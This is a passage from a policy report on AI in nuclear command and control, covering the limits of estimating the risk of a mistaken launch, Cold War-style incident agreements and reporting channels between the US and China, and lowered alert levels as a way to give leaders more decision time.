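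The most serious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities involved. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, quotes Sisson's remark that there is "no widely accepted analytical means" of estimating how likely an AI-powered military crisis is. In Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), Paul Scharre points to the lack of data on nuclear war and notes that self-driving cars still crash despite abundant training data. The historical record is too short to fill the gap. The United States has run missile-warning systems since about 1960 without a mistaken launch, but if the risk was the same every year, that record shows with 95% confidence only that it was below about 5% a year. Showing in the same way that the risk was below 1 in 10 million a year would take about 30 million years without a mistaken launch.

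Saltini and Pan accept that human and organisational failures are hard to quantify and that states may find the whole calculation impossible. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a bare promise of human control guarantees. It could also help engineers compare designs, because engineers can be fairly sure that an independent backup is safer than a shared one without knowing the exact risk of either.

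A ceiling on mistaken launches would also need a limit on missed attacks, because a contractor could otherwise meet the ceiling with a warning system set so cautiously that it missed real attacks. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025) describes this as part of the "always/never" problem, in which nuclear forces must always be ready if needed but never be used in error.

### Exchanges between rivals

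Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (6 November 2026) examined the planned US–China dialogue and incident channel two weeks before Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding. She judges the two measures as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. She argues that they are not arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI. She looks to the Cold War for guidance, but cautions that today's politics and the nature of AI bring new challenges as well as opportunities.

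Several Cold War agreements offer models. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* presents Christian Ruhl's case for two of them, the 1963 hotline and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet ambassador in Washington had depended on a telegraph company's messenger. In the 1971 agreement, they promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. Su and colleagues add a 1972 agreement on encounters at sea and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, which restricted harmful interference with the other side's command networks.

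These agreements could work without inspectors because both sides wanted to avoid the same accidents and could often see a breach for themselves. For example, a captain knows when another ship has come too close. Similar rules could cover an underwater drone that follows a missile submarine, or an AI agent that enters a warning network. They would be much less useful when an American program misreads satellite data, because Chinese officers would not learn of the error unless Washington told them.

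The two governments could still describe failures in retired systems, compare testing methods and share designs for safeguards without exposing current weaknesses. Su and colleagues point to past cooperation among nuclear states on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. A government can explain how such a lock works without revealing the code.

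Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. The first reports could begin with what governments have already made public. Kimball quotes the head of U.S. Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. Chinese officials could ask whether the command uses AI to assess an attack.

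Exchanging reports of failures would mainly reduce the risk that a conventional crisis leads to nuclear war, by making it less likely that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. Each government could confirm that the other had answered and compare the answers with its own intelligence, but it could not confirm that the other had reported its worst failures. Selective reports might therefore create false confidence, which could be more dangerous than open suspicion.

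Nuclear command may also get little time on the agenda. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, calls misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising subject for the renewed dialogue. Lonergan notes that China also sees AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the party.

Expectations are modest in Washington too. CNAS (2026), a think tank there, writes that talks can at best help keep AI from causing crises and help leaders stop a slide into conflict. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system. Such a conversation may be more useful than it sounds, because neither government wants its own warning system to raise a false alarm about an attack. Each therefore has a reason to fix a fault it learns about, even if no one can force it to.

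### More time to decide

Kimball also proposes that nuclear-armed states move away from plans for prompt retaliation and agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. States could move away from prompt retaliation by lowering alert levels, for example by storing warheads apart from their missiles so that a launch takes hours to prepare. This would directly address the risk that software shortens the time available to question a warning. It would also make every false warning less dangerous, because officers could wait to see whether any missiles landed.

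Lower alert levels are easier to verify than any limit on software. Inspectors could look at a missile to confirm that it had no warhead, and satellites might detect convoys bringing warheads back. If the warheads stayed in place, a promise to wait out an attack would be as hard to check as a change in software.

The strongest argument against storing warheads separately is that it could make a crisis worse. If war seemed likely, each side might rush to put its warheads back and fear that the other would finish first, which could tempt one of them to strike early. Submarines at sea would reduce that temptation. Congress also forbids the Pentagon to reduce the alert level of its land-based missiles, so an administration that wanted to offer separate storage to China or Russia would first need Congress to change the law.

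*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that the risks and benefits of AI in nuclear command can be judged only in light of a country's forces, doctrine and priorities. A country that does not plan to fire within minutes can survive a software error that might be fatal for one that does. Yet the workshop report from the Federation of American Scientists found no agreed American method for comparing an AI tool with a change of doctrine that might have a similar effect. The Pentagon could spend years testing software that gives a president three more minutes to decide without considering whether a lower alert level would give him several hours.
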